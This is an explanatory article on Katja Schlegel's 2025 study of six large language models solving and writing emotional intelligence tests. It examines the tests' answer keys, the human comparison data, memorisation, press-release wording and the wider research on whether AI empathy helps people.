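# Katja Schlegel on whether AI understands emotions, and what it could be used for

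## Who is Katja Schlegel, and what did her 2025 study test?

Katja Schlegel is a psychologist at the University of Bern, in Switzerland, who builds tests of emotional intelligence. She has given such tests to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and respond to language, such as those behind ChatGPT. In May 2025, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro reported in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025) that six LLMs averaged 81% correct on five tests on which people averaged 56%. The universities of Bern and Geneva announced the result together the next day; the English version of their release is the University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* (2025). Schlegel has made few public remarks on the subject. They concern what LLMs know about emotions, how such knowledge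 differs from feeling anything, and how it might be used in education, coaching and conflict management.

Katja Schlegel has worked on emotion tests since her doctoral thesis, which was on the Geneva Emotion Recognition Test (2013), according to the University of Geneva's profile *Dr. Katja Schlegel*. In that test, people watch clips of actors and name the emotion on display. She later created the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK) with Klaus Scherer, one of her thesis supervisors, and the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), a workplace test, with Marcello Mortillaro, a co-author of the 2025 study. The GEMOK and the GECo supply three of that study's five measures, so a model scores high on those three by agreeing with an answer key that Schlegel helped write.

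She is a lecturer at the University of Bern, where she runs a lab on emotional competence "in analog and digital environments". AI is a small part of the lab's work, and the university's page *Research PD Dr. Katja Schlegel* lists LLMs and emotional intelligence tests sixth of seven topics. She has worked on the subject since at least October 2023, when she and her colleagues preregistered three of the human studies (filed their plans publicly in advance). Her February 2024 conference contribution, *ChatGPT is proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2024), shares most of its title with the later paper.

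Schlegel measures *ability* emotional intelligence, which is skill at recognising, understanding and managing emotions, as shown on tasks with better and worse answers. Mortillaro and Schlegel (2023), in *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement*, contrast it with *trait* emotional intelligence, which is how people see their own emotional skills and which researchers measure by questionnaire. Only the ability version makes much sense for a chatbot, because an LLM's rating of its own emotional skills is only a self-description, whereas its answers to questions about someone's feelings can be scored. Schlegel and her co-authors connect this kind of reasoning with cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, as distinct from feeling it too.

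### Where the correct answers come from

All five tests are situational judgment tests. Each item describes a situation and offers several responses, and the test-taker chooses the best one. In an example from the press release, a colleague steals Michael's idea and is praised for it. Michael can argue with the colleague, go to his superior, resent it in silence or steal an idea back. Going to his superior is scored as correct. Someone has to judge which response is best, so a score is only as meaningful as the method used to choose the correct answers.

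Experts decided the correct answers for the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), which has 44 items on what a person in difficulty should do. MacCann (2006), in *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, the Sydney thesis in which the test originated, describes two panels, of twelve and six people, drawn from emotion researchers, psychologists, therapists and life coaches. *ASSESSING EI*, the published supplement to the test, lists their answers to each item. When Surbhi starts a job where nobody is friendly, 83% of the experts chose making an effort to talk to people, and the rest chose concentrating on his work. The experts agreed less on other items. When a junior employee blames Teo for a fault in his equipment, half chose ignoring the accusation and half chose explaining that the fault was not his, while the option with the highest average rating (learn more about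 the equipment) got no votes. Schlegel and colleagues scored every STEM answer as right or wrong, which hides such splits. Mortillaro and Schlegel had already named disagreement among experts as a weakness of this way of scoring.

MacCann also developed the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), whose 42 items mostly ask what someone is likely to feel. Its answer key comes from appraisal theory rather than a panel. According to this theory, a person's evaluation of an event produces the emotion more than the event itself does. MacCann used the version by the American psychologist Ira Roseman, in which a few questions about the event, asked in turn, narrow the possible emotions down to one.

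In one test item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

1. Does he want this to happen? Presumably yes. Regret and sadness belong to unwanted events, so both drop out.
2. Is it certain, or only possible? The supervisor is leaving. Hope belongs to outcomes that are still open, so it goes too.
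3. Does the event bring something good, or take away something bad? This is what separates the two emotions that remain. In the theory that Roseman, Spindel and Jose tested in *Appraisals of Emotion-Eliciting Events* (1990), joy follows when an event serves a wish to obtain a reward, and relief follows when it serves a wish to avoid a punishment. Alfonso has gained nothing new. Something unpleasant has stopped, and so the correct answer is relief.

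The supplement also includes an abstract version of this rule, in which an unwanted situation becomes less likely or stops, and a story version about Eve, whose irritating neighbour moves to another state. The answer options are the same five emotions each time.

A real Alfonso could feel joy, and Roseman's theory allows for this because the emotion depends on how Alfonso himself sees the situation. The links between appraisals and emotions are also looser than a multiple-choice key suggests. Roseman (2018), in *Functions of Anger in the Emotion System*, cites a study by the psychologist Tong in which an appraisal of unfairness gave a 21% chance of anger. Unfairness, unpleasantness and another person's responsibility together raised this only to 39%. A "correct" answer on the STEU is therefore one that matches a well-supported theory of what people tend to feel, not a report of what any particular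 person felt.

The 2025 study used the GEMOK-Blends, the part of Schlegel and Scherer's test that has longer stories with two emotions in each. In one of its 20 items, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band. She feels like dancing, her heart speeds up, she closes her eyes and she wants the moment to last. The test-taker must choose between pairs such as "joy and pride" and "pleasure and interest". The writers put five kinds of cues in every story: how the person appraises the situation, what she feels, what she is inclined to do, how she expresses herself and what her body does. The correct answer is based on earlier theory and research on which cues go with which emotion.

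The two remaining measures are subtests of the GECo. *Emotion Regulation* concerns one's own emotions. Its 28 items describe annoyances and worries at work, such as a boss who responds to the end of a big project by complaining that other projects were neglected. For each item, the test-taker picks two of four thoughts. By the standards of research on emotion regulation, two are adaptive, such as accepting the situation or turning to something positive, and two are maladaptive, such as blaming oneself or brooding. Each adaptive choice earns half a point.

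*Emotion Management* concerns other people's emotions and is the least obvious of the five. The responses in its 20 items represent five ways of handling conflict: avoiding, accommodating, competing, compromising and collaborating. Each is correct four times, so a test-taker who always accommodates scores 20%. Völker, Schlegel and Mortillaro (2025), in *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities in Conflict Management*, explain the scoring of one item. A colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker's meeting. Cancelling the meeting and taking him for coffee is warm but scores nothing. The correct response is to stay with him until he has calmed down a little, at the risk of being late, because this attends to his distress and still respects the constraints of the situation.

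The University of Geneva's *The Geneva Emotional COmpetence Test Manual v1.0* describes the GECo's Regulation subtest as asking for the thoughts people would most likely have, and does not list it among the subtests that measure maximal performance, the best a person can do. Völker and colleagues describe the Management question as one about typical behaviour too. Someone who knows that brooding is unhelpful may therefore still answer, honestly, that she would brood. Schlegel and colleagues gave the LLMs the original instructions, which they summarise as choosing the correct option. If the models answered the GECo questions by choosing the correct option and the people answered with what they would typically do, some of the gap between their scores on these two subtests comes from how the questions were interpreted rather than from a difference in knowledge.

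### What the models and the people scored

The six models were OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Microsoft's Copilot 365, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek's V3. In December 2024 and January 2025, each model took every test ten times, each time in a new conversation. The researchers pasted in the instructions and as many items as the character limit allowed, then entered the rest in further prompts. They had preregistered a plan to give each test once to ChatGPT-4 alone, and added the other five models and the repetitions later. The makers have since replaced all six models with newer ones, so the scores apply only to the versions tested that winter.

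No new group of people sat down alongside the models for this comparison. The 56% comes from the studies in which the tests' creators had first validated them. For the STEU these were 200 undergraduates in Australia, and 112 of the same students supplied the STEM score. The GEMOK-Blends figure comes from 180 English-speaking workers on MTurk, a website for small paid online tasks, and the GECo figures from English-speaking undergraduates and university staff with an average age of 22. (Schlegel and colleagues assign this last group to the GECo's second validation study in their text, and to the first, with 149 people, in their table.)

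The last column below gives a second set of human scores on the original tests. These come from the other half of the project, in which 467 new participants took both the original tests and AI-written ones.

| Test | Six models: mean (lowest to highest model) | People in the original validation study | New participants, original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 78% (75–83%) | 52% | 69% (short form) |
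| STEU | 78% (72–85%) | 60% | 63% (short form) |
| GEMOK-Blends | 85% (80–90%) | 67% | 68% |
| GECo Regulation | 86% (78–92%) | 56% | 54% |
| GECo Management | 75% (67–85%) | 45% | 54% |

On every test, even the weakest model did better than the average person in the validation study. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored highest across all five tests, with 84%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, with 76%. The new participants, who were mostly in their thirties and forties and not students, averaged 62%. This comparison is rougher because they took shortened versions of the STEM and STEU that the models did not take separately, but it suggests that the headline gap of 25 points would be closer to 20 with different participants.

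People scored 56% on GECo Regulation, barely above the 50% they would average by ticking two options at random, since half the options are adaptive. Many of them were probably describing their habits, which the question's wording encourages, because it seems unlikely that adults know almost nothing about coping with a bad day at work. The statistical tests treat the sixty runs (six models, ten attempts each) as sixty separate test-takers. But repeated runs of one model hardly differed, and on two of the tests DeepSeek V3's scores did not vary to two decimal places, so the tiny p-values add little to the plain percentages.

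### New items from ChatGPT-4

Schlegel and colleagues meant the second half of the study as the more rigorous check, in which ChatGPT-4 had to write test items, a harder task than choosing answers from a list. They took the model's first attempt at each test, told it the correct answers to the items it had missed, and asked it to write new items with answers. They revised the prompts until the output met each test's formal requirements, such as offering all five ways of handling conflict in every GECo Management item. The final prompts produced 105 new scenarios.

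To check whether the model had simply reworded the old items, the researchers had 434 people rate how similar each new scenario was to each original one, on a scale from 1 to 7. About 12% of the new scenarios scored 5 or more against at least one original. These pairs mostly shared a setting, such as a nerve-racking presentation, but differed in the details or the emotion.

The researchers then tested 467 native English speakers from the United States and Britain in five online studies of 90 to 97 people each. Each participant took both the original and the ChatGPT-4 version of one test, in random order, without being told that an AI had written one of them. Participants also rated how clear and realistic the situations were, sorted them into piles by content, and took a vocabulary test and another emotional intelligence test. The researchers used these last two tests to check whether scores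 on both versions correlated with the same other abilities. Averaged over the five tests, the two versions were about equally hard, with 62% correct on the originals and 63% on ChatGPT-4's, though the differences on individual tests were considerably larger.

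## What did she say AI knows about emotions, and does the study support it?

Schlegel has made weaker and stronger claims about what LLMs know about emotions, and the study better supports the weaker ones. The most careful claim is in the paper, where Schlegel and colleagues conclude that LLMs can give responses "consistent with accurate knowledge about human emotions and their regulation". This claim is only about the responses and could be true whatever process produces them. The three authors acknowledge that this process remains unclear.

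She went further in June 2025, when she said in an interview for Medical Xpress' *Large language models excel at creating and solving emotional intelligence tests* that being able to solve and write such tests "reflects a high level of conceptual understanding of emotions". She did not define the phrase, but it suggests an ability to apply ideas such as relief or acceptance correctly to new cases. She was more cautious about chatbots and tutors that deal with people's feelings, saying that LLMs, "at the very least, can emulate" the emotional reasoning such work requires. Emulating reasoning means matching its results, so one can accept this claim without accepting that a model understands anything.

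Marcello Mortillaro makes the strongest claim. In the University of Geneva's English press release, he says that the AIs "not only understand emotions" but also know what emotionally intelligent behaviour involves. In the French version, *Et si l’IA comprenait les émotions mieux que nous?* (2025), he says only that they have knowledge about emotions, which is closer to the paper. Schlegel's quotations in the release are about the choice of tests and the quality of the AI-written ones. News sites have mixed the two researchers up. The Brighter Side of News' *Artificial intelligence understands feelings better than people, study finds*, for example, attributes Mortillaro's remark about LLMs creating new scenarios to Schlegel.

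Still, the two do not differ much. Mortillaro also co-wrote the cautious paper. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a Springer Nature Communities post in which the study's researchers write as "we", credits the models with "a robust understanding of emotional cues", adding "at least in structured settings".

### Michael's stolen idea

In the release's example, someone has stolen Michael's idea, and the correct answer is to go to his superior rather than argue, resent it silently or steal an idea back. To choose that answer, a model has to connect a short story with four possible actions and judge which would serve Michael best. Guessing among four options would average 25%. The models averaged 78% on the STEM, which uses the same format, so they were doing more than guessing.

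But people can answer without working out what Michael feels, because three of the options break ordinary rules of office conduct and the remaining one is correct. This depends heavily on how the wrong options are worded. A Swiss newspaper item, *Mehr emotionale Intelligenz von KI als von Menschen* (2025), retold the example but changed the option of arguing with the colleague to seeking a direct conversation. Many sensible people would do that before going to the boss, so the official answer is no longer obvious.

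### The press release and the paper

The release gives the models' average as 82%, against 81% in the paper, which hardly matters. It is more misleading that people supposedly took the same five tests "in parallel". The phrase is in all three language versions, and the Swiss newspaper repeated it, although the 56% for people comes from older validation studies. Schlegel got this right when she told Medical Xpress that the team had used "human averages from previous studies". (The site's own summary has LLMs doing "almost as well as humans", which is wrong in the other direction.)

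In The Star's *Are you more emotionally intelligent than an AI chatbot?*, Mortillaro says that the team told the models nothing about emotional intelligence, not even that they were taking a test. But the models did receive the tests' original instructions.

In the English release, Schlegel says the AI-written tests proved "as reliable, clear and realistic as the original tests". In the German version, the University of Bern's *Kann KI Emotionen besser verstehen als wir?* (2025), she says *ähnlich* ("similarly") instead of "as", and the French version has the same sense. "Similarly" fits the paper better because of how the researchers compared the two sets of tests.

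A small or noisy study can miss a real difference, so failing to find one does not show that two things are the same. The researchers therefore used equivalence tests.

1. They chose the smallest difference they would care about, and set it at *d* = 0.20. Cohen's *d* is an average difference divided by a standard deviation, a measure of spread. Here the spread is that of the differences between each person's two scores. On realism, for instance, ChatGPT-4's items averaged 80.8 out of 100 and the originals 79.6, which gives a *d* of 0.13.
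2. They tested whether the data ruled out a true difference above +0.20, and also whether the data ruled out one below −0.20.
3. Only if the data ruled out both did they call the versions equivalent.

The researchers report that only difficulty passed the equivalence test, with a *d* of 0.06. Participants found ChatGPT-4's items slightly more realistic but less varied, sorting them into an average of 6.4 piles, compared with 6.9 for the originals. The researchers could not establish equivalence for clarity, internal consistency or correlations with other tests. All these differences were below *d* = 0.25. However, some of the estimates were imprecise, and the confidence interval for internal consistency reaches 0.55, slightly above the 0.50 that the researchers give as the limit for all of them.

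The published result for clarity looks like a mistake. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.01, which is entirely within the margin of ±0.20 and so establishes equivalence. The published test statistic roughly matches what one gets with a margin of 0.2 points on the 100-point scale instead of 0.2 standard deviations. The clarity data therefore probably support even Schlegel's English wording.

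Reliability is another matter, and so is difficulty once the five tests are taken one by one.

| Test | Correct, original | Correct, ChatGPT-4's version | Internal consistency, original / new | Correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM (short form) | 69% | 93% | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.35 |
| STEU (short form) | 63% | 62% | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.42 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68% | 47% | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.27 |
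| GECo Regulation | 54% | 65% | 0.76 / 0.94 | 0.74 |
| GECo Management | 54% | 49% | 0.49 / 0.43 | 0.42 |

ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM was much easier than the original (*d* = 1.8), and its version of the GEMOK-Blends was much harder (*d* = 1.3). These differences largely cancel out in the average. The five tests were therefore equivalent in difficulty to the originals when pooled, but four of them were not when compared separately.

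Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) measures how closely a test's items agree in ranking the people who take it, with a maximum of 1. The new STEU's alpha was 0.11, which means its items had almost nothing in common. By this measure, it is less reliable than the original, though the original's 0.41 is also poor.

The last column shows whether people who did well on one version also did well on the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that both versions put people in exactly the same order, and 0 would mean that there was no relation. The average was 0.46, which Schlegel and colleagues call strong. About a fifth of the variation in scores on one version goes with variation in scores on the other. Most of these tests are too inconsistent to correlate very highly with anything, so 0.46 is respectable, but it does not make the two versions interchangeable.

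### The "statistically expected answer"

Most of the outside opinions in Live Science's *New study claims AI 'understands' emotion better than us* were doubtful. The five people quoted come from software, IT and online search, not from emotion research. Taimur Ijlal, an information security expert in the finance industry, said the AI "gave the statistically expected answer more often". Nauman Jaffar, who runs a company making documentation software for mental health professionals, attributed the result to pattern recognition. Wyatt Mayham, founder of an IT consultancy, compared it to judging a therapist by a BuzzFeed quiz. Marcos Alves, whose company makes a chatbot for Brazilian truck drivers, was more positive about the study. He thought it was useful to test whether an LLM can spot emotional cues before adding the noise of real situations.

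Ijlal has a good point. Suppose that on every question, 56% of people choose the right answer and the rest are split among the wrong ones. The average person then scores 56%, but a machine that always gave the most popular answer would score 100%. An LLM trained on the writing of millions of people might have a similar advantage, so it could beat the average person without any insight that the crowd lacks. To test whether an LLM is better than people, it would therefore be fairer to compare its score with that of the most popular human answers than with the average person's score.

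Two of the study's results fit this explanation. The six models agreed closely with one another, and they tended to do better on the items that people found easier. (The correlation between people and models across the 105 items was 0.46, which matches the earlier figure for the AI-written tests only by coincidence.) Schlegel and colleagues read this correlation as a sign that people and LLMs may use the cues in the text in similar ways, which is also possible.

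However, LLMs do not always choose the answer most people choose. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) gave a teamwork test to five chatbots and 276 applicants for pilot training. In one of the test's twelve situations, 59% of the applicants identified the best action, but none of the chatbots did in any of their ten attempts.

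The "expected" answer may also be the knowledgeable one here. In the STEU, test-takers must say what Alfonso is *most likely* to feel when his unpleasant supervisor leaves. Someone who reliably knows what people are likely to feel has the knowledge this test measures, however they acquired it. The objection weakens Mortillaro's claim that AI can "understand emotions" and the case for reading much depth into Schlegel's "conceptual understanding", but it does little to weaken the claim that the results are "consistent with accurate knowledge".

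### Had the models seen the tests before?

Memorisation would be a more damaging explanation. The STEM and STEU items are online in a published supplement, along with the experts' answers to the STEM, and the GEMOK-Blends items are on a journal publisher's website. The models' training data may have included this material.

LLMs do absorb psychological tests. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, checked 21 models on four popular questionnaires about personality, values and morals. When asked to fill in the missing key word of each item, the models succeeded for 39% of items on average, and GPT-5 for 79%. They were almost perfect at naming the trait that an item measures, but they may be able to do that just by understanding the item. Han and colleagues did not include emotional intelligence tests, which are probably less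 common online than the personality questionnaires they used.

Two results suggest that memorisation explains at most part of the models' scores. A model that had memorised the STEM's answers should score higher than 78%. The models' highest average, 86%, was on GECo Regulation, whose items are under copyright, so Schlegel and colleagues could print only summaries of them. This comparison is crude because the tests differ in other ways.

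Mittelstädt and colleagues offer cleaner evidence, because they deliberately chose a test whose answer key was not public, so the chatbots could not have looked up the answers. The pilot applicants, a strong group for this kind of test, averaged 14.2 on a scale from −24 to +24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Copilot 17.5 and the weakest chatbot, Gemini, 13.9, which was not significantly below the applicants' average. When the chatbots missed the experts' choice, they mostly picked the next best option.

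Another way to check is to reword the questions and see whether scores fall. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports such an experiment on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Changing the surface wording lowered six models' scores by 7 percentage points on average, and by nearly 20 on questions about law and ethics. If scores on the emotion tests fell by the average amount, the models would keep most of their lead over people, but a drop as large as the one in law and ethics would leave little of it.

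### Later tests of the same knowledge

Other researchers have since given the STEU to LLMs and found a smaller advantage over humans. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) reports scores of 80% for GPT-4o, 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 71% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its human comparison group, 118 psychology students in Sydney, had scored 71%, well above the 60% in the validation study that Schlegel's team used. Only GPT-4o clearly outscored these students. Copilot got 59%, compared with 78% for Copilot 365 in Schlegel's test, so scores can vary under the same product name. The smallest models scored at or near chance, so the questions are not trivial for a language model.

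Models' answers can also change because of irrelevant details about the user. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models the STEU with and without a profile of the user, after removing items whose answers might reasonably depend on who the user is. The remaining questions are about other people, so someone who firmly understood the emotions involved would give the same answers whoever was asking. Yet the scores of 11 models changed significantly, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 91% to 80% when the user was privileged and to 77% when the user was disadvantaged, and Llama 3.2 90B dropped by about 20 points with either kind of profile. Several small models' scores barely changed.

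The answer key also sometimes counts a sensible answer as wrong. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study by Dalal and colleagues in which people rated how plausible a model's "wrong" STEU answers were. Some turned out to be reasonable readings of the situation.

Newly written questions avoid the memorisation problem, and LLMs have done considerably worse on one such set. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, with 480 new items in Chinese and English. In English, GPT-5 recognised 60% of openly expressed emotions but only 32% of hidden ones, and no model got above 38% on the hidden ones. In one scenario, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models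 identified the colleague's emotion as hurt, but the answer key lists dissatisfaction.

That item is open to argument, and low scores on a new test may also mean that the test is hard or its answer key is debatable. They do not show that people would do better. But the result bears directly on Schlegel's claim, because the stories in her tests spell out most of what a reader needs to know. The paper lists this among its limitations, noting that the tests do not show how LLMs handle situations that require reading between the lines.

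### Does writing new questions show more?

Schlegel and her co-authors base the stronger claim on the second half of the study. She told Medical Xpress that this half tested whether LLMs "can reason about emotions deeply enough to build valid tests themselves". To write a good new test question, a model has to invent a situation, come up with tempting wrong options, and identify the right one, which it cannot do by recalling an old answer.

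This argument fails if ChatGPT-4 only reworded the originals, but the similarity ratings suggest that it mostly did not. For 57% of the new scenarios, even the closest original was rated no more than 4 out of 7 for similarity. The highest rating, 6.7, went to two stories about losing a promotion to a colleague. In another pair, rated 5.6, the new scenario is about Susan, who dreads flying and has a trip ahead, and the original is about Martina, who has a phobia of flying and a new contract that requires a flight. Both pairs share a theme, but the new scenarios are not copies. However, the raters did not see the answer options, and they compared the scenarios only with the original tests. Fear of flying and messy housemates are common subjects, and the study cannot show how much ChatGPT-4 drew on other texts.

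The researchers also gave ChatGPT-4 a lot of help. It averaged 79% on the tests, so they had probably corrected about one in five of its answers before it wrote any questions. It was therefore working from a full set of solved examples. Correcting the model and revising the prompts is a sensible way to produce a test, but it makes the result weaker evidence of what the model knew unaided.

The best evidence that ChatGPT-4 has real knowledge of emotions is the correlation of 0.46 between scores on the original tests and scores on its versions. ChatGPT-4 decided which answers to its own items were correct, and people who did well on the original tests tended to agree with it. They would have had no particular tendency to do so if it had decided badly. The tendency was strongest for GECo Regulation, which asks people to tell helpful thoughts from unhelpful ones, and weakest for the GEMOK-Blends,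 where the item writer has to combine two emotions and their bodily signs in one story. For some of ChatGPT-4's GEMOK items, only a few participants chose the "correct" answer. Those items may have been hard, or the model may have been wrong about the emotions.

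## How does she separate understanding emotions from feeling them?

A reader answering the question about Alfonso has to work out that he will feel relief, but does not have to feel it themselves. Schlegel and her co-authors limit their claims about LLMs based on this difference. They write in their Springer Nature Communities post that cognitive empathy, which is understanding what others feel, "appears well within" LLMs' capabilities, but that affective empathy, which is feeling what others feel, "may remain out of reach for current systems".

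"May" is weaker than a claim that today's models feel nothing, and "current" leaves the question open for later ones. The study doesn't support a firmer claim, because none of its five tests measures feeling, in people or in machines. A person could do well on all of them without feeling the emotions involved.

The joint press release does not distinguish between understanding emotions and feeling them. Schlegel came close to doing so when she told Medical Xpress, without taking a side, about a lively debate over whether AI can have empathy, which she described as the capacity "to understand, share, and respond to others' emotions".

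Schlegel and colleagues set that debate aside early in the paper. They accept that it matters whether ChatGPT can truly convey empathy, especially for people's acceptance of chatbots. But they write that a "more fundamental and pragmatic question" is how well an LLM's answers fit accurate reasoning about emotions, their causes and ways of regulating them. They argue that such reasoning is a prerequisite for everything else. For example, a chatbot that mistakes a bereaved user's grief for annoyance will fail that user, whether or not it feels anything.

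This gives Schlegel and her co-authors a question they can test, but it also means they judge the two kinds of empathy by different standards. They judge understanding by a model's answers, and feeling by whether there is an experience behind those answers. If answers were enough in both cases, LLMs would pass on affective empathy too, since any of them can write "I feel your pain". If both required something behind the answers, cognitive empathy would also be in doubt, because the researchers say they do not know how the models arrive at their answers. There is a fair case for treating the two differently, since understanding matters mostly for what one can do with it, whereas a feeling is an experience by definition.

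### Acting as if it cares

The researchers also write in the post that AI agents, even without subjective experience, "can behave as if they understand and care" by giving advice, listening actively and helping users feel supported. They think this may be enough "to produce meaningful outcomes" in many settings, from mental health bots to caregiving robots. They make the same argument in the paper about chatbots and tools that help managers look after employees' well-being.

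The argument is stronger for advice than for comfort. If Michael asks whether to tell his superior that his idea was stolen, the advice is equally good or bad whoever gives it. But feeling heard may depend on believing that someone is listening.

The word "care" also implies motivational empathy, which is concern for the other person and a wish to help. Psychologists often count this as a third component, but the post's two-part distinction leaves it out. Someone can understand a colleague's distress, and even share it, and still walk away. The tests do not measure this component either, so a model that picks the best way to treat a crying colleague has not shown any wish to help him.

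Schlegel and her co-authors even see an advantage in a helper without moods. People read emotions less well when they are tired or stressed, and they sometimes avoid reading them accurately because the truth would be uncomfortable. According to the post, LLMs "can deliver optimal performance in every interaction". The study supports this only weakly, because the models' steady scores came only from multiple-choice tests. Fang and colleagues found that models' STEU scores dropped when the models had a profile of the user, which counts against the claim about "every interaction".

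### Does empathy have to cost something?

The post cites researchers on both sides of the empathy debate. In *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues set aside whether AI can have empathy and ask what its "expressions of empathy" do for the people who receive them. They gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic psychology experiments. Its sympathy did not wane, it was equally warm to strangers and to different social groups, and it did not propose bending the rules for someone it had sympathised with. These were informal trials of one product, so they are more a reason to do research than a finding. They also cite studies in which people told virtual agents things they would have kept from a person, and felt as good afterwards as people who had confided in a human.

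They also see risks. People who get used to AI's endless patience may find their friends' sympathy disappointing, and people who leave the consoling to AI may get worse at it, much as drivers who rely on GPS may get worse at finding their way. A chatbot that validates everything may also validate a wish to exploit someone.

They consider it dishonest to hide the source of the sympathy, and unethical for a technology to rely on "human naivete" to work. This condition makes the "as if" argument harder, because an AI that acts as if it cares has to help people who know it is a machine.

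In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, doubts that AI can do this. Her interest in the subject began with Koko, an online peer-support service that let its users write messages with the help of an OpenAI model. According to The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), a report on her lecture, Koko's chief executive said that people rated these messages well above those written by humans alone. The service dropped the feature after a public controversy. Perry uses the term "artificial-empathy paradox" to describe how such messages are effective until recipients learn where they came from.

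Her first reason is that someone who knows that a machine wrote the words cannot sense that anyone shares their pain. Her second is that human empathy is demanding and limited, so a friend who chooses to spend an evening listening to you shows that you matter. AI "entails no emotional or time cost", in a line quoted in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024), so its attention doesn't show this. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry adds that human empathy changes what we expect of a person later on. A chatbot would have said much the same to anybody, but a neighbour who sits with you after a funeral will probably help next year too.

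Tagesson and Stenseke, two philosophers at Lund University, reply that the value of empathy does not depend only on what the recipient believes. A parent's empathy is good for a child even if the child doubts it. Beliefs about AI can also change. In one experiment they cite, people who had heard that an AI had caring motives found it more empathetic than did people who had heard that it had manipulative motives or none.

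Another of their arguments is less convincing. They cite a study in which learning that empathy is unlimited made people more willing to hug a member of another group, and they doubt that the people hugged would value the hug less if they knew about this belief. But such a hug still takes up someone's time. Tagesson and Stenseke have a better answer to the complaint that a chatbot is warm to everybody. They suggest an AI tuned to treat one person as more important than anyone else, though it still wouldn't sacrifice anything as a human would.

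### The same reply with a different label

Perry helped to test her claim about recipients. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with more than 6,000 people, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*. In the first study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience. The researchers told some that an AI would reply and others that another participant would. Everyone waited 60 seconds and then got a reply from GPT-4.

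People who thought a human had replied rated the reply as more empathic (Cohen's *d* = 0.34) and gave higher ratings on a measure of mutual warmth, uplift and trust (*d* = 0.43). Both effects are fairly small. With a *d* of 0.34, for two people picked at random, one from each group, the one who thought a human had replied would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

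These figures come from *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), in which a Stanford PhD student repeated the study with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect was somewhat larger, at 0.47, among the 272 people in her analysis. People who thought an AI had replied still rated the reply above 8 out of 10 for empathy on average. Perry had written in 2023 that knowing the source "demolishes any potential" for sensing that someone shares one's pain, but in these ratings the AI label lowered perceived empathy and did not remove most of it.

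How much an AI label lowers a reply's rating depends on the kind of empathy the reply expresses. In a later study, Rubin and colleagues had the AI write three kinds of message. Some named the emotion ("it seems like you're very angry or sad"), some claimed to share it, and some offered support ("I'm here for you"). People rated replies that only showed understanding almost the same under either label. They rated replies that expressed shared feeling or concern higher if they thought a human had written them. Zhao found the same pattern.

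So recipients seem to make much the same distinction as Schlegel's post. They accept understanding from a machine but discount its sympathy. This supports her emphasis on cognitive empathy and weakens the "as if they care" step, because a chatbot's claim to care is the kind of remark people discount most when it is labelled as AI-generated.

People's choices give more support to Perry's side. When Rubin and colleagues offered an immediate AI reply or a later human one, many people chose to wait for the human. Some waited even when a human would only read their story and not reply.

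### Real human replies

GPT-4 wrote every reply in the first study, including those labelled as human, so the study isolates the effect of the label but does not compare AI with people. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, varied both the label and the actual author. (Ruben and Rubin are different researchers.) They took 65 medical questions from a Reddit forum, each with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 people read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers had told them, truthfully or not, who wrote the answer.

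| Actual author | Readers believed a physician wrote it | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The actual author made a difference of about one point, and the label about 0.3. The researchers reported effect sizes (partial eta squared) of 0.60 for the author and 0.17 for the label, both large by the usual standards. They appear to have calculated these from averages for each question, which smooths out disagreement between readers, so the gaps in points are easier to interpret. An answer that readers correctly believed came from a chatbot still beat one they correctly believed came from a physician.

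The physicians were a weak comparison, though. They were answering strangers on a forum, and trained coders who did not know who had written each answer found theirs far more hurried than ChatGPT's. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) shows how much the choice of human writers matters. Participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as a father's sudden death, and each time chose between a human and an AI reply, both correctly labelled. When undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, participants rated the AI's about 0.8 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. When the human replies came from a selected set, written partly by trained crisis responders, the gap shrank to about 0.2.

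In the first three studies, participants nonetheless chose the human reply 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, a clear but not strong preference.

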